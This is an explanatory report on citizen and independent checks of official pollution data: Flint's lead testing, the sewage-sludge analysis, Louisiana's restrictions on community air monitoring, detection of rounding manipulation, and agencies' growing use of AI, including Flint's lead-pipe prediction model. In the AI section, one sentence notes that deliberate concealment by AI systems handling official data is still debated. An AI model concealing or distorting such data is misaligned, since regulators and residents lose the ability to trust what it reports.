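Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because few of the volunteers' homes had lead service lines and children's blood tests separately showed a rise in lead. The official test is also supposed to target high-risk homes, so a sample that leaned towards them was closer to the legal method than a random sample.

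Pittsburgh's water authority tests taps for customers who ask. *Assessment of Lead in Drinking Water from Multiple Drinking Water Sampling Programs* reports that a larger share of homes had requested a test in the postal areas where more of the samples contained detectable lead. The researchers suggest that people may have heard about their neighbours' results or about lead pipes nearby. Tests on request are a good way to find contaminated homes, but because of this self-selection, their average probably overstates the lead in a typical one.

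### When volunteers and the state found opposite trends

After Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015, the state chose 739 homes as "sentinel" sites and had most of them tested every two weeks for two months. Over the same period, any resident could pick up a free kit and send in a sample. State officials used the sentinel results to argue that the water was steadily improving, but the voluntary samples showed lead rising.

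*The drinking water contamination crisis in Flint* (2017) analysed nearly 25,000 samples collected from more than 10,000 homes over 11 months. Goovaerts (2017), in *Monitoring the aftermath of Flint drinking water contamination crisis*, looked for an explanation in who had been tested.

He found that homes with more lead were more likely to send in repeat samples. This can produce a rising trend even if the water stays the same. Suppose 100 homes test their water in January. Ten have 50 parts per billion of lead and the other 90 have 2, so the average is 6.8. In February the lead levels are unchanged, but all ten high-lead homes test again and only 30 of the others do, so the average rises to 14.

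In other respects, Goovaerts found the voluntary sample more representative than the state's fixed sentinel sites. The voluntary sample's mix of building ages and lead service lines was close to that of the whole city. The sentinel homes with lead lines were mostly built between 1935 and 1950 and stood in less poor areas. Two of the poorest wards had no sentinel site with a lead line, even though the share of children with raised blood lead had tripled in one of the areas left out.

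Correcting for these differences brought the two sets of results closer together, but the trends still went in opposite directions. The programmes must therefore have differed in some way that Goovaerts could not adjust for, such as how people took their samples. Virginia Tech avoided part of the problem by returning to the same households. The 90th percentile in those households fell between August 2015 and March 2016, which supports the general direction of the state's results, but two rounds seven months apart cannot show what happened within the state's two-month period.

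People in Flint kept arguing about whether officials had neglected some neighbourhoods. Masten (2019), an engineer at Michigan State University who had tested the city's water independently, asked in her reply, *Guest Blog*, what evidence there was of neglect. She pointed to a May 2018 map that showed monitoring stations spread evenly across the city, including its poorer areas. But those stations check for chlorine and bacteria, not lead, so the map is not evidence against Goovaerts's finding about the sentinel sites in 2016.

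### Checking tap samples against sewage sludge

Most of the lead that comes out of a city's taps goes down the drain, and much of it ends up in the sludge at the wastewater plant. Flint's plant has measured metals in its sludge every month for more than 25 years. These measurements don't depend on which homes are chosen for testing or how residents collect samples, and the staff who took the sludge samples had no part in testing drinking water. More than 95% of the wastewater comes from homes, so industry contributes little.

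Roy and Edwards obtained these records through freedom-of-information requests. To convert lead in sludge to lead in tap water, they used a line that they had fitted to Virginia Tech's five rounds of home sampling:

lead in sludge = 0.37 × lead at the tap + 1.41

Lead in sludge is measured in kilograms per month. Lead at the tap, in parts per billion, is the average of the 90th percentiles for the first and second bottles. The 1.41 represents lead from sources other than plumbing. Because sludge takes a few weeks to pass through the plant, the researchers compared each month's sludge with the previous month's water.

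Applying the formula to three of the averages they report gives:

| Period | Lead in sludge (kg per month) | Estimated lead at the tap (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 to October 2013, before the switch | 9.3 | 21 |
| April 2014 to October 2015, river water | 10.2 | 24 |
| January to June 2019 | 5.0 | 10 |

The average lead level for the whole period on river water was only about 10% higher than before the switch. Roy and Edwards explain in an Undark opinion article, *From Sewage Sludge, a New Perspective on the Flint Water Crisis*, that more than three quarters of the additional lead came in June, July and August 2014. They think rust containing lead broke off the pipe walls soon after the switch, and that this then slowed. For the rest of the crisis, lead was in the same range as before the switch. Mother Jones' *A Brand New Look at Lead Contamination in Flint* (2019) put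 that earlier level at about 20 parts per billion and called it too high.

The residents were right that the city exceeded the lead limit and that its official figure was wrong. But they collected their samples in August 2015, a year after the worst was over, and much of the lead they found may have been there before the switch, when official tests had also failed to reveal it.

The records also suggested a peak in mid-2011 that was about 50% higher than the one in 2014. Flint was still buying Detroit's treated water then, and neither officials nor residents had noticed anything. Children's blood lead had risen that year too, but earlier researchers had attributed it to random variation. Roy and Edwards have no obvious explanation for the 2011 peak.

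Sludge cannot show which homes have lead, and it includes water from showers and washing machines that nobody drank. The formula also depends on the volunteers' samples, so if these were consistently too high, the estimates for the tap will be too. The formula affects the size of the peaks in parts per billion, but not their timing. The August 2015 survey gives an average of about 19 parts per billion for the two bottles, while the worst month on river water, with 24.5 kilograms in the sludge, converts to about 62, far outside the range in which anyone could compare sludge with taps. Roy and Edwards recommend adding proper error estimates to future versions.

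For more recent years the methods agree fairly well. In the second half of 2018, the official 90th percentile and the result of Masten's independent test were both 4 parts per billion. The prediction from sludge was between 4 and 8.

### Was Flint's water "normal" again?

In September 2017 Edwards announced that lead in Flint was "back to normal levels for a city with old lead pipes". The National Science Foundation and Virginia Tech had paid for his team's first survey, but EPA, one of the agencies that had failed Flint, contributed $168,307 towards the later rounds. Truthdig's *Fraudulence in Flint* argued against the announcement.

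One criticism concerned the small number of homes. The 2017 round covered 138, but to estimate what a lawful test would find, Edwards used only 17 that he believed had lead service lines and 17 others chosen at random. With 34 samples, the 90th percentile is the 31st value, so only three homes lie above it, and one or two different homes could have moved it noticeably. Edwards replied that he had repeated the random choice many times to see how much the result changed. Those repeats tested the choice of the second 17, but the estimate still relied on a small number of homes with lead lines.

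Another problem was that nobody had inspected the pipes. Edwards relied on the University of Michigan-Flint's map of service lines, which came from city records last updated in 1984. Between 11,000 and 13,000 homes had no code for their pipe. By May 2017, 22% of the excavations to replace lead lines had found copper instead. If some of the 17 homes had copper lines, the estimate was probably too low. Edwards conceded that he did not know for sure and said that utilities across the country use imperfect records. *Effectiveness of Prevailing Flush Guidelines to Prevent Exposure to Lead* reports that researchers in New Orleans had too little information about pipes to judge whether the city complied with the rule.

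Pieper and colleagues used the same map to show that the city had tested very few homes with lead lines in 2015. Anyone who rejects the map as evidence of improvement also has to give up some of the evidence against the original official figure.

Truthdig also objected that the survey used fewer homes than the Lead and Copper Rule (LCR) requires and that two of its five rounds took place in March and November, outside the months set by a court settlement. These points would matter for a legal compliance test. Edwards said his survey was unofficial and could only indicate whether the city was testing properly, although his team had published "calculated LCR results".

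Masten's test was a better check. The state had agreed to it in the settlement with residents and environmental groups, who were allowed to monitor the work. She tested 92 homes believed to have lead lines. *90%'ile = 3.9 ppb in Flint Tier 1 homes*, on the Flint Water Study website of Edwards's team, reports a 90th-percentile lead level of 3.9 ppb. However, she used the same map and sampled mostly in the cooler months, when less lead dissolves from pipes. The lead content of the sludge, which depends on neither the map nor the choice of homes, also fell. Together these results are strong evidence that Flint's water had improved.

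Whether it was "normal" is partly a question of values. Yanna Lambrinidou, a social scientist at Virginia Tech who had once worked with Edwards, argued that using the word meant asking residents to accept harm as ordinary, since the rule permits lead levels that can damage health. Truthdig found 137 home samples above 15 parts per billion in the state's data from August 2017 onwards. This is consistent with an official figure below 15, because that figure is the 90th percentile and a tenth of homes can be above it, but the high readings mattered a great deal to the people in those homes. The environmental group NRDC accepted that lead levels were improving but said that Masten's results did not show whether the water was safe.

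In practice, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. On the team's website, Edwards wrote that drinking water from a lead service line carries health risks in any city. He recommended that all Flint households filter water for drinking and cooking while the state was handing out free filters.

Truthdig showed that the EPA had paid for the work, but not that the grant had changed a measurement. According to Edwards's website, the grants went to the university and did not raise his pay. It was still fair to ask whether the funding had influenced the results, since Edwards himself had warned in 2016 that scientists were too often "skewing results in favor of a funding agency". A second test controlled by someone else was a better way to answer that question than an assurance of good faith.

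The team made accusations of its own. In *Citizen Science During the Flint, Michigan Federal Water Emergency*, Roy and Edwards (2019) wrote that social justice advocates are sometimes willing to embrace faulty methods, or even misconduct, to achieve a populist aim. The fishing sinkers show that bad samples did circulate in Flint, but Roy and Edwards were part of the dispute they described, so their account is not neutral. The team was not neutral about the sludge findings either. In 2015 it had little reason to make the crisis it had exposed look smaller, but by 2020 it was arguing with people who said the crisis had never ended.

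### Did expecting harm affect Flint's children?

The team's most contentious paper was about schools rather than water. In the 2019–20 school year, 22.7% of pupils in Flint's public schools received special education, compared with 14.7% in Detroit and 13.5% in Michigan as a whole. News reports and some experts blamed lead. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment*, by Roy, Edwards and two researchers in New Zealand, proposed another explanation. A nocebo effect is harm caused by expecting harm. If parents, teachers and children hear for years that lead has damaged the children's brains, the children may do worse because everyone expects them to.

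The argument rests mainly on a comparison with Detroit, which has similar levels of poverty and had used the same water as Flint for decades before the switch. From 2011 to 2019, the share of young children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was at least 47% lower in Flint than in Detroit. Even in 2014, Flint's share was 3.72%, barely above the Michigan average of 3.52%. Michigan Public's *a new study finds childrens blood lead levels in flint are declining* (2018) also reported higher shares in Detroit (7.5%) and Grand Rapids (8%) at the time of Flint's switch. Roy and his co-authors reason that if lead were driving special education numbers, Detroit should have been worse off.

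Their figures for different age groups are consistent with this. Enrolment rose among pupils aged 6 to 21, but not significantly among those who were in the womb or under one during the crisis and should have been most vulnerable to lead. The increase came after the crisis had been widely publicised. At an event for schoolchildren in March 2017, Roy and Edwards heard several teachers say that Flint's children were brain-damaged and that there was little point in trying to teach them.

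This is reasonable evidence against blaming lead for the whole increase. It is much weaker evidence for a nocebo effect, because nobody measured what parents or teachers expected of particular children and then tracked how those children did. The paper also reports that special education in Flint rose as blood lead fell, with a correlation of −0.79. But the correlation has only one data point per year, and any two trends that move in opposite directions over the same years will be negatively correlated.

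Other explanations are possible. Before the crisis, Flint's schools were short of money and had not properly followed special education rules, so some children who needed help may not have received it. Afterwards, there was money for services, and a screening programme could have identified more of these children. Roy and his co-authors acknowledge that a deliberate effort to make up for what had happened may explain part of the increase. The stress of the crisis could also have affected children, whatever their parents believed about lead.

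A higher average blood lead level in Detroit also does not show that lead did no harm in Flint. The paper cites research in which children's IQ fell fastest at the lowest levels of exposure, by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre. Blood tests covered only about 40% of young children in Flint's county and in Detroit in 2016, and the school data left out charter schools, which almost half of Flint's pupils attended. Above all, the researchers had totals for each city and could not link a child's blood test to the same child's school record, so they could not tell whether the children who entered special education were those exposed to the most lead.

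## When do officials accept outside results, and does their own reporting improve?

Officials rarely accept an outside result without checking it. In most places where they conceded, they first ran their own test or re-examined data they already held, then acted on what they found. The outside result mattered because it made such a check hard to refuse.

Officials took weeks to years to act on outside results, and sometimes they have not acted at all. Northern Public Radio's *Grassroots air monitoring helps people track pollution in their own backyards* (2026) describes one such case in Sulphur, Louisiana, a city of 22,000 surrounded by more than a dozen industrial plants. In 2021 Cynthia Robertson, who runs the nonprofit Micah 6:8 Mission there, began measuring fine particles with sensors that cost about $300 each. She posted the results on Facebook every morning, and friends with lung disease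 checked them before gardening. A federal grant later paid for two better stations at about $55,000 each. Robertson hoped to force the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality to act, but by January 2026 the department had not opened any investigation based on a community group's readings.

| Case | Official check that followed | Who could force a change | Approximate time from first outside results |
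|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | State's own analysis of children's blood tests | Governor | Six weeks to the change of water |
| Hong Kong | Housing Authority's tap tests | The Authority, which runs the estates | Under ten weeks to finding lead at 11 estates |
| Los Angeles | EPA's test of 100 lots | FEMA, which paid for the cleanup | Ten months to FEMA's agreement to test |
| Washington (blood tests) | A second study that CDC had left out | Congressional subcommittee | A year |
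| Diesel cars | California's road tests | Regulators who approve new models | Over a year |
| Beijing | City's own fine-particle monitors | City government | Over three years |
| Sulphur | None | State environment department | No action by January 2026 |

### What made officials check

Using a recognised laboratory helped most in Hong Kong, where the only question was whether the water contained lead. It helps less when officials accept the result but dispute what it means. A better laboratory could not have settled whether the lead in Flint came from household plumbing, as Michigan's spokesman claimed, or whether any deeper contamination in Los Angeles predated the fire, as FEMA argued.

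Outside testers could succeed without following the legal test, and following it was not enough to guarantee success. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen succeeded because they tested cars on ordinary roads instead of using the legal test. Flint's volunteers followed much of the legal method but did not sample the official pool of homes, so their result did not count. Agreeing on the method beforehand worked better. Michigan had accepted Susan Masten's later test of Flint's water in a court settlement before anyone knew what she would find, which made the result harder for either side to reject.

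A second, independent set of data did more to persuade officials, especially when the data were their own. Michigan's health department dismissed the hospital's findings on children's blood until its own epidemiologists found the same rise in its records, so it could no longer blame the outsiders' methods. In Louisville, Kentucky, residents had long complained of smells from Rubbertown, a complex of chemical plants. According to Grist's *America's air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters*, the city's air pollution agency, EPA and others studied the air together in the early 2000s and confirmed that levels of toxic chemicals were unacceptable. The city tightened its rules and kept measuring. More than 15 years later, regulators reported that toxic contaminants in the area's air had fallen by almost 80%.

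Press coverage publicized several of these disputes but did not settle them. Michigan dismissed the EPA memo about Flint's lead even after its contents became public, and coverage of Sulphur has not changed Louisiana's position either. Volkswagen confessed only when regulators threatened to block its new models, because it then had more to lose by refusing than by admitting the truth. Louisiana's environment department faces few consequences for ignoring Robertson's readings.

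Seven cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes, but they suggest that good evidence has no effect unless someone with authority has to respond to it.

### The case for approved methods only

Regulators have a reasonable argument for refusing to punish a company based on readings from a cheap sensor. Eben Cross, an atmospheric chemist who co-founded a sensor company, told Northern Public Radio that such devices tend to be less sensitive and precise than official monitors. Some cannot measure the toxic gases that worry people near chemical plants. Jess Loizeaux, a spokesperson for the chemical company Chemours, told Grist that the company objects to enforcement based on results that trained technicians have not verified, but not to community monitoring itself.

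An official can be right to doubt an alarm even when the sensor is fairly good. Suppose a state has 100 sensors near factories. On one day in 1,000, the factory beside a sensor exceeds its limit, and the sensor always detects it. On one ordinary day in 100, the sensor reports a breach that didn't happen, perhaps because of fog or a failing part. In a year the sensors will report about 36 real breaches and 365 false ones, so about ten in eleven alarms will be false. Fining a factory for each alarm would be unjust, and residents who rushed indoors each time would soon stop paying attention.

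But an alarm in this example still raises the chance of a real breach from one in 1,000 to about one in 11, which is ample reason to send an inspector with an approved instrument. EPA officials made a similar distinction in a 2020 memo, writing that commercial sensors "should not be used in a regulatory context" but could help to find pollution hot spots and choose sites for official monitors. The risk of false alarms therefore justifies checking community data before imposing a penalty, but not ignoring the data.

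Air is harder to check than water or soil because a cloud of gas disperses, while a source such as a lead pipe stays in place. *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (Alexander, 2026) describes a leak of naphtha, a flammable liquid, at a refinery in Garyville, Louisiana, in August 2023. The Coast Guard received a report at 6:50 in the evening, and the state began monitoring the air more than six hours later. The leak caught fire at about seven the next morning, and residents within two miles received an evacuation order at 10:15. If only official readings count and no official is there to take them, a short release may leave no usable evidence.

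Few communities can afford instruments that regulators would accept. Louisiana's environment department puts the cost of a regulatory monitoring site at $791,000, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run it, according to Public Citizen's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Cross prices a single monitor at up to $60,000, so the department's figure presumably covers several instruments and the buildings and power they need. Robertson's sensors cost $300 each, so the price of one official site would buy more than 2,600 of them.

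Experts can be as reluctant as regulators to accept outside results. Nine years after the Fukushima accident, Van Oudheusden (2020) found in *Residents Rallied to Measure Radiation After Fukushima* that nuclear researchers often hesitated to use Safecast's measurements. They had some reason for caution because the project's calibration was poorly documented and its readings were low. Yet three Japanese cities had worked with Safecast to map their roads. Such maps may be accurate enough for comparing streets but not for calculating people's doses.

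### Louisiana's air-monitoring law

In May 2024 Louisiana became the first state to restrict the use of community air data by law. The Louisiana Chemistry Association, an industry group, helped to draft the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act, usually called CAMRA. The act covers measurements of outdoor air by anyone using public or private money, which means nearly everyone except the owners and operators of polluting plants, who have their own rules. It has four main requirements:

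1. A group that measures the air in order to allege a violation must use methods or standards that EPA has approved.
2. Equipment and analysis must follow EPA's most current approved methods. A state-accredited laboratory must do the analysis, or the group must certify the quality of its methods or equipment. Proprietary equipment is not acceptable.
3. Any release of data must explain what the data mean, their limits and their uncertainties.
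4. Community data alone cannot prove that a plant has broken the rules. Neither the state nor anyone else may use data that fall short of the act to allege a violation.

Parts of this are good practice. A map of air pollution ought to state its uncertainties, and many community maps would be better if they did. But the first requirement applies only to people who allege a violation. A group that used a $300 sensor and reported clean air would be exempt, although a cheap sensor can miss pollution as easily as it can falsely detect it. The fourth requirement is stricter than accuracy requires, because it prevents community data from proving a violation alone even if a group has bought approved monitors and followed every step.

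The ban on proprietary equipment could also exclude some of the best instruments. In 2023 Peter DeCarlo and other researchers at Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through the industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Alexander reports that they found cancer risks far above EPA's figures in some areas. DeCarlo objected in L'Observateur's *Louisiana faces lawsuit over ban on air pollution monitoring by community groups* (2025) that the act overlooks instruments faster and more sensitive than older ones. EPA takes time to approve a method, so a rule that admits only approved methods will always lag behind what scientists can measure.

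Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent community groups, calculates that a group breaking the act could face civil penalties of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million if the violation was deliberate. Robertson's organisation had reported unhealthy air near a complex of chemical plants on more than two thirds of the days it measured. It stopped sharing such findings when the act took effect, as did other groups. Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks in St. Rose, began collecting air samples in her yard in 2023. She stopped after the act passed, and told Alexander, "I shut my mouth like they wanted me to."

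In May 2025 six groups, including Robertson's, sued three state officials in federal court. Environmental Integrity Project's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) asks the court to declare the act invalid and to stop the officials from enforcing it. The groups argue that the act violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government. They also argue that it conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act, which lets any person sue a polluter and lets EPA act on any information available to it. Two scientific societies, one for lung specialists, asked to file a brief in support. Association for Advancing Participatory Sciences' *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) explains how community monitoring works and its value.

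The state replied that the groups had misread the act. In the argument quoted by Public Citizen, the state says the act governs only how the environment department uses community data in its own enforcement cases, and does not stop anyone from collecting readings, publishing them or criticising the government. The head of the Louisiana Chemistry Association has defended the act in similar terms. If a court adopted this interpretation, Kyereh could go back to sampling her yard and telling her neighbours what she found.

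The act's wording is hard to reconcile with that reading. The requirement about explaining data covers "any release or communication", with no mention of enforcement, and the ban on alleging violations extends to "any person". In a February 2025 report, the department itself described the act as setting standards for outsiders who monitor the air. The state's assurance also would not bind a later official who took a stricter view. In September 2025, the groups asked the judge to rule in their favour. Public Citizen's case summary, *Rise St. James v. Burdette*, listed no ruling as of December 2025, and Grist still described the restrictions as current in September 2026.

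The act might matter less if official monitors covered the same places and pollutants. Alexander found that ten of Louisiana's 25 largest industrial air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. The closest station to Dow Chemical's plant in Plaquemine, which releases the carcinogen ethylene oxide, is about eight miles away and measures only ozone. The state does not monitor ethylene oxide, chloroprene or formaldehyde, although researchers attribute most of the area's cancer risk from air pollution to those three.

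Plants often test the gas in their chimneys only about once a year and estimate their emissions the rest of the time. In 2024 EPA ordered many chemical plants to measure six carcinogens around their boundaries. Michael Koerber, a former deputy director of EPA's air-quality planning office, told Northern Public Radio that a similar rule for oil refineries had been "very effective" at reducing toxic releases. The Trump administration has since exempted more than 60 petrochemical plants from the new rule and is considering whether to repeal it.

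Kentucky and Ohio have passed laws like Louisiana's, and legislators in West Virginia have proposed one. Grist reports that when legislators there offered a version designed to make community data accurate, industry resisted it. A Chemours official complained in an internal email that it "essentially codifies what we are trying to prevent". One email does not establish the motives of everyone who supports these laws, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's public position that it objects only to unverified data.

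### Rounded lead results before and after Flint

A scandal in one city might also change what officials elsewhere report. In *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding*, Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in the 90th-percentile lead values that American water systems reported from 2011 to 2020. They focused on two thresholds: 5 parts per billion, above which a system has to keep testing frequently, and the action level of 15. A system that reports exactly 5 or 15 has not exceeded that threshold.

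Economists usually look for manipulation by checking whether too many values fall just on the favourable side of a threshold. They assume that without manipulation, values would be spread smoothly, so that 14.7 would be about as common as 15.0. But if a laboratory rounds to whole numbers, every 14.7 and every 15.3 becomes a 15, and the resulting spike may look like manipulation.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that 50 systems report values from 13 to 17 parts per billion:

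| Reported value | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, if all round honestly | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Systems, if some shade their results | 12 | 11 | 16 | 5 | 6 |

Honest rounding produces a spike at every whole number, and 15 does not stand out from its neighbours. The bottom row has six more systems at 15 than rounding would explain, and six too few at 16 and 17. With real data, nobody knows what the honest row would have looked like, so economists have to estimate it. Andarge and colleagues developed a statistical test that allows for rounding, and a way to estimate how much manipulation remains after accounting for it.

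Economists found suspicious clusters of values exactly at the thresholds in reports from before Michigan's governor declared the Flint emergency in January 2016. The clusters involved about 3% of medium-sized water systems and 0.5% of small ones. According to UMass Amherst, most of the small systems involved were in Alabama, while the medium-sized ones were spread across the country. After the emergency, the clusters almost vanished, and the reported values came closer to what the economists would expect from honest reporting.

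This is good evidence that reporting changed, but the reason is less clear. After Flint, EPA issued new guidance that discouraged water systems from sampling low-risk homes or manipulating how people collected water. At about the same time, reporters began to examine other cities. EcoWatch's *These 33 Cities Cheated on Lead Contamination Tests, Similar to Flint, Michigan* publicized one such investigation in June 2016, and many of the water departments it named replied that EPA had never given them clear instructions. Managers therefore received stricter advice and had new reason to fear exposure within the same few months.

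To separate the two causes, researchers would need water systems that were exposed to only one of them, for instance if some states had adopted the guidance a year later than their neighbours. UMass Amherst describes the guidance as covering how to choose homes and fill bottles, not rounding, which is a slight reason to credit public scrutiny. But a manager who learned that EPA was looking closely at lead tests might have stopped rounding results favourably even if the guidance didn't mention it.

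The improvement is also limited, because the test examines only the numbers that systems report, not the water in people's kitchens. Flint had reported 6 and then 11 parts per billion, neither of them at a threshold, so they would not have looked suspicious. A system that stopped rounding down but kept testing the wrong homes would seem to have reformed. David Keiser, one of the economists, suggests using the method on air-quality data, where it would have the same limitation. But the method can be run cheaply on thousands of systems at once, and Andarge and colleagues have published their data and code for others to use.

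### Embassy monitors and cleaner air

Better reporting does little for residents unless their air or water also improves. The US embassy's readings in Beijing were part of a programme that monitored the air at American diplomatic posts around the world and published the results as they came in. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, studied more than 40 posts in places with little reliable monitoring of their own. They could compare how pollution changed in cities with and without an embassy monitor because the monitors were installed over several years.

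ZME Science's *Sharing real time air quality data can bring down air pollution levels* (2022) reports that fine-particle levels in cities with a monitor fell by an average of 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre relative to cities without one. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Real-Time Air Quality Monitoring Linked to Drop in Pollution* (2022) gives the same range. Estimates of the lives saved vary much more. ZME Science reports 303 premature deaths avoided each year in the median city, while the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* gives 895, assuming the whole city benefited. The estimates probably differ because they count different numbers of people as breathing the cleaner air.

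Jha and La Nauze also found signs of how the readings might have worked. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that Google searches for terms such as "air quality" rose after a nearby embassy began publishing readings, so local people seem to have noticed them. The economists suggest that daily readings may also have given governments the evidence they needed to bring in pollution policies. The search data and this suggestion don't show which policies changed or whether the readings prompted them.

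The main weakness is that the cities were not chosen at random. American diplomats may have wanted monitors most where dirty air was already a public issue, and governments in those cities may have been about to act anyway. Comparing each city with its own past accounts for constant differences between cities, such as climate or geography, but not for political attitudes that were changing when the monitor arrived. The result is plausible and covers many countries, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

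The United States has since stopped sharing the data, and Rebecca L. Root reports that 36 countries lost access to them. If the monitors did lower pollution, it might now rise again in those cities, which would provide a second test of the theory. Some of these countries have no other public air data, so a rise could easily go unnoticed.

### Public and private complaints in China

In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized experiment covering nearly 25,000 major polluters, which together produced more than 75% of China's industrial emissions. About a third of them were breaking pollution standards at the start. When a firm exceeded a standard, the researchers decided at random whether citizen volunteers would appeal for action, and whether the appeal would be public, on the social network Weibo, or private, through a government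 hotline or a message to an official or the firm.

Buntaine and colleagues report that public appeals to the regulator reduced violations by more than 60%, air emissions by 12.2% and water emissions by 3.7%. Private appeals led to smaller improvements. Because the firms that drew complaints were chosen at random, they should otherwise have resembled the firms that did not. The difference between public and private appeals suggests that publicity itself was a cause.

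Violations could fall by 60% while pollution fell by only 12.2% because a small cut can bring a firm under its limit. A firm with a limit of 100 units that cuts its emissions from 105 to 99 ends its violation with a reduction of under 6%. Residents breathe the emissions, so the 12.2% figure is the better guide to what they gained from cleaner factories.

The improvement seems to have been a real gain. Regulators with limited staff could have shifted their attention to firms that faced appeals and let others pollute more, so Buntaine and colleagues randomly varied the share of firms that faced appeals in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. Firms without appeals did not become dirtier where many of their neighbours faced appeals.

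The researchers think public appeals made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest over pollution. This may limit how far the result applies elsewhere, since officials who answer to voters or courts may not respond to a few Weibo posts as quickly as officials who fear unrest. In Louisiana, the public has often complained about the air for years, without comparable results.

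The experiment also tested public pressure rather than outside measurement. Dialogue Earth's *People power* explains that the researchers identified violations from open data. China has the world's largest system for continuously monitoring industrial emissions, and the volunteers asked officials to act on figures the officials already had. If a factory's monitor read too low, the data would have shown no violation, and nobody in the experiment would have complained.

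## What changes when AI systems handle the official data?

The Chinese volunteers relied on official data, which depend on how officials choose sites and clean and summarise readings. Officials have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems. In an AI-mediated channel, AI systems carry out or shape at least one step of the reporting chain. The best-documented example, a search for lead pipes in Flint, improved the city's data. The failures on record are mostly ordinary errors, while deliberate concealment by an AI system is still debated.

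### Where agencies use AI

*Environmental AI in 2025* (Aidala and Hansen, 2025) reports that American agencies began building machine-learning models into routine monitoring and enforcement that year. The extent of this use is hard to determine. E&E News' *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets* found 103 uses on an internal EPA list, compared with 17 the agency had reported in December 2024, but the 103 include systems that existed only as designs or ideas. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) counted 82 items on EPA's published list, some of them retired, and judged adoption "more aspirational than real".

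EPA uses a model trained on past compliance records to choose which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect. If inspectors rarely visited a certain kind of plant, the records will show few violations there, and the model may keep sending inspectors elsewhere.

AI systems also look for unusual readings. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the water utility has 51 flow meters and five level monitors in its sewers. A machine-learning tool searches for early signs of a blockage, according to the City of Raleigh's *Machine Learning Projects*.

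One of EPA's regional offices is testing generative AI to summarise public comments and draft replies. National Law Review notes that EPA does not class this use as high-impact, because the summaries are not the main basis for its decisions. The agency is also preparing a system to search documents, photographs and videos for breaches of its lead-paint rules. It plans to have AI draft enforcement actions, though officials would still decide whether a firm had complied.

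Agencies have little guidance on using AI with sampling and monitoring data. ITRC (2025), a coalition of environmental regulators, gave this as a reason for a proposed project on the subject.

### The search for Flint's lead pipes

In 2016 Flint had money to replace its lead service lines but did not know which homes had them. Digging up a line that turned out to be copper cost about $2,500, half the price of a replacement. The city's records were over 100,000 index cards in a basement and a set of hand-marked maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with what workers later found. Of 1,489 homes listed as copper, 355 (24%) had lead in the part of the line that runs under the street. The citywide share was probably lower, since workers often dug where they expected lead.

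The researchers built a model to estimate the probability that each address had a hazardous line, meaning one with lead or galvanised pipe. It worked in a cycle:

1. The model compared homes where someone had already seen the pipes. It learned how those with hazardous lines differed from the rest in age, value, location and old city records.
2. It gave every other address a probability. In neighbourhoods with few inspections, it pulled the estimates towards the city average.
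3. Crews inspected a selection of homes, including some where the model was unsure. They used a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, for as little as $250 a home.
4. Other crews were to replace the lines at the addresses with the highest probabilities. In practice the model had less influence on this choice, which was more political.
5. The researchers added what the crews had found and ran the model again.

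The hydrovac inspections were needed because the first homes dug up weren't a representative sample. By late September 2016 contractors had found lead in 165 of 171 lines, but officials had picked those homes partly because their water contained a lot of lead. From early results and the city's records, the researchers estimated that Flint needed to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines.

The final count was far lower. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that the city found 12,980 lead lines, including 1,380 that it capped instead of replacing. The estimates and the final count are not strictly comparable, because the researchers were unsure how many of Flint's many empty homes to count, but even the lowest estimate was 59% above the final count. The 2016 estimate of lead pipes was too high because of a different bias from the one in 2015, when a biased choice of homes made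 the official lead figure too low.

By September 2017, the model correctly classified about 91.6% of the 1,606 homes that Abernethy and colleagues had kept out of its training. They report that it found 97% of hazardous lines, but they also give a false-negative rate of 27%, which would mean that it missed 27% of them. They add that the model labelled 81% of the homes hazardous. That fits the overall accuracy only if the model missed about 3% of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones, so the two error rates were probably swapped. If so, most of the model's mistakes were false alarms, which waste money but don't leave a household drinking from a lead pipe.

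More than three quarters of the homes in that test had hazardous lines, compared with 41% of the addresses the city eventually checked. At the same error rates, the model would have been right about 83% of the time on the city's actual mix of pipes.

### What happened when the contractor dropped the model

*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019, reprinted from *The Atlantic*) reports that by the end of 2017 workers had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 (70%). The city then hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, which did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018 crews had dug at another 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567 (15%).

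Replacing lead service lines costs more when fewer digs find lead. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) puts the cost of a replacement at $5,000 and of an unnecessary dig at $3,000. If 70% of digs find lead, replacing 100 lines costs about $630,000. If only 15% do, it costs about $2.2 million, because crews also have to dig up about 567 safe lines.

The fall had other causes besides abandoning the model. The 2017 crews had worked in the areas with the most lead. Mayor Karen Weaver then asked AECOM to dig in every ward, and later at every house on selected blocks, because residents had complained that crews checked their neighbours' pipes but not their own. She also ended the cheap hydrovac inspections after crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper through a small hole.

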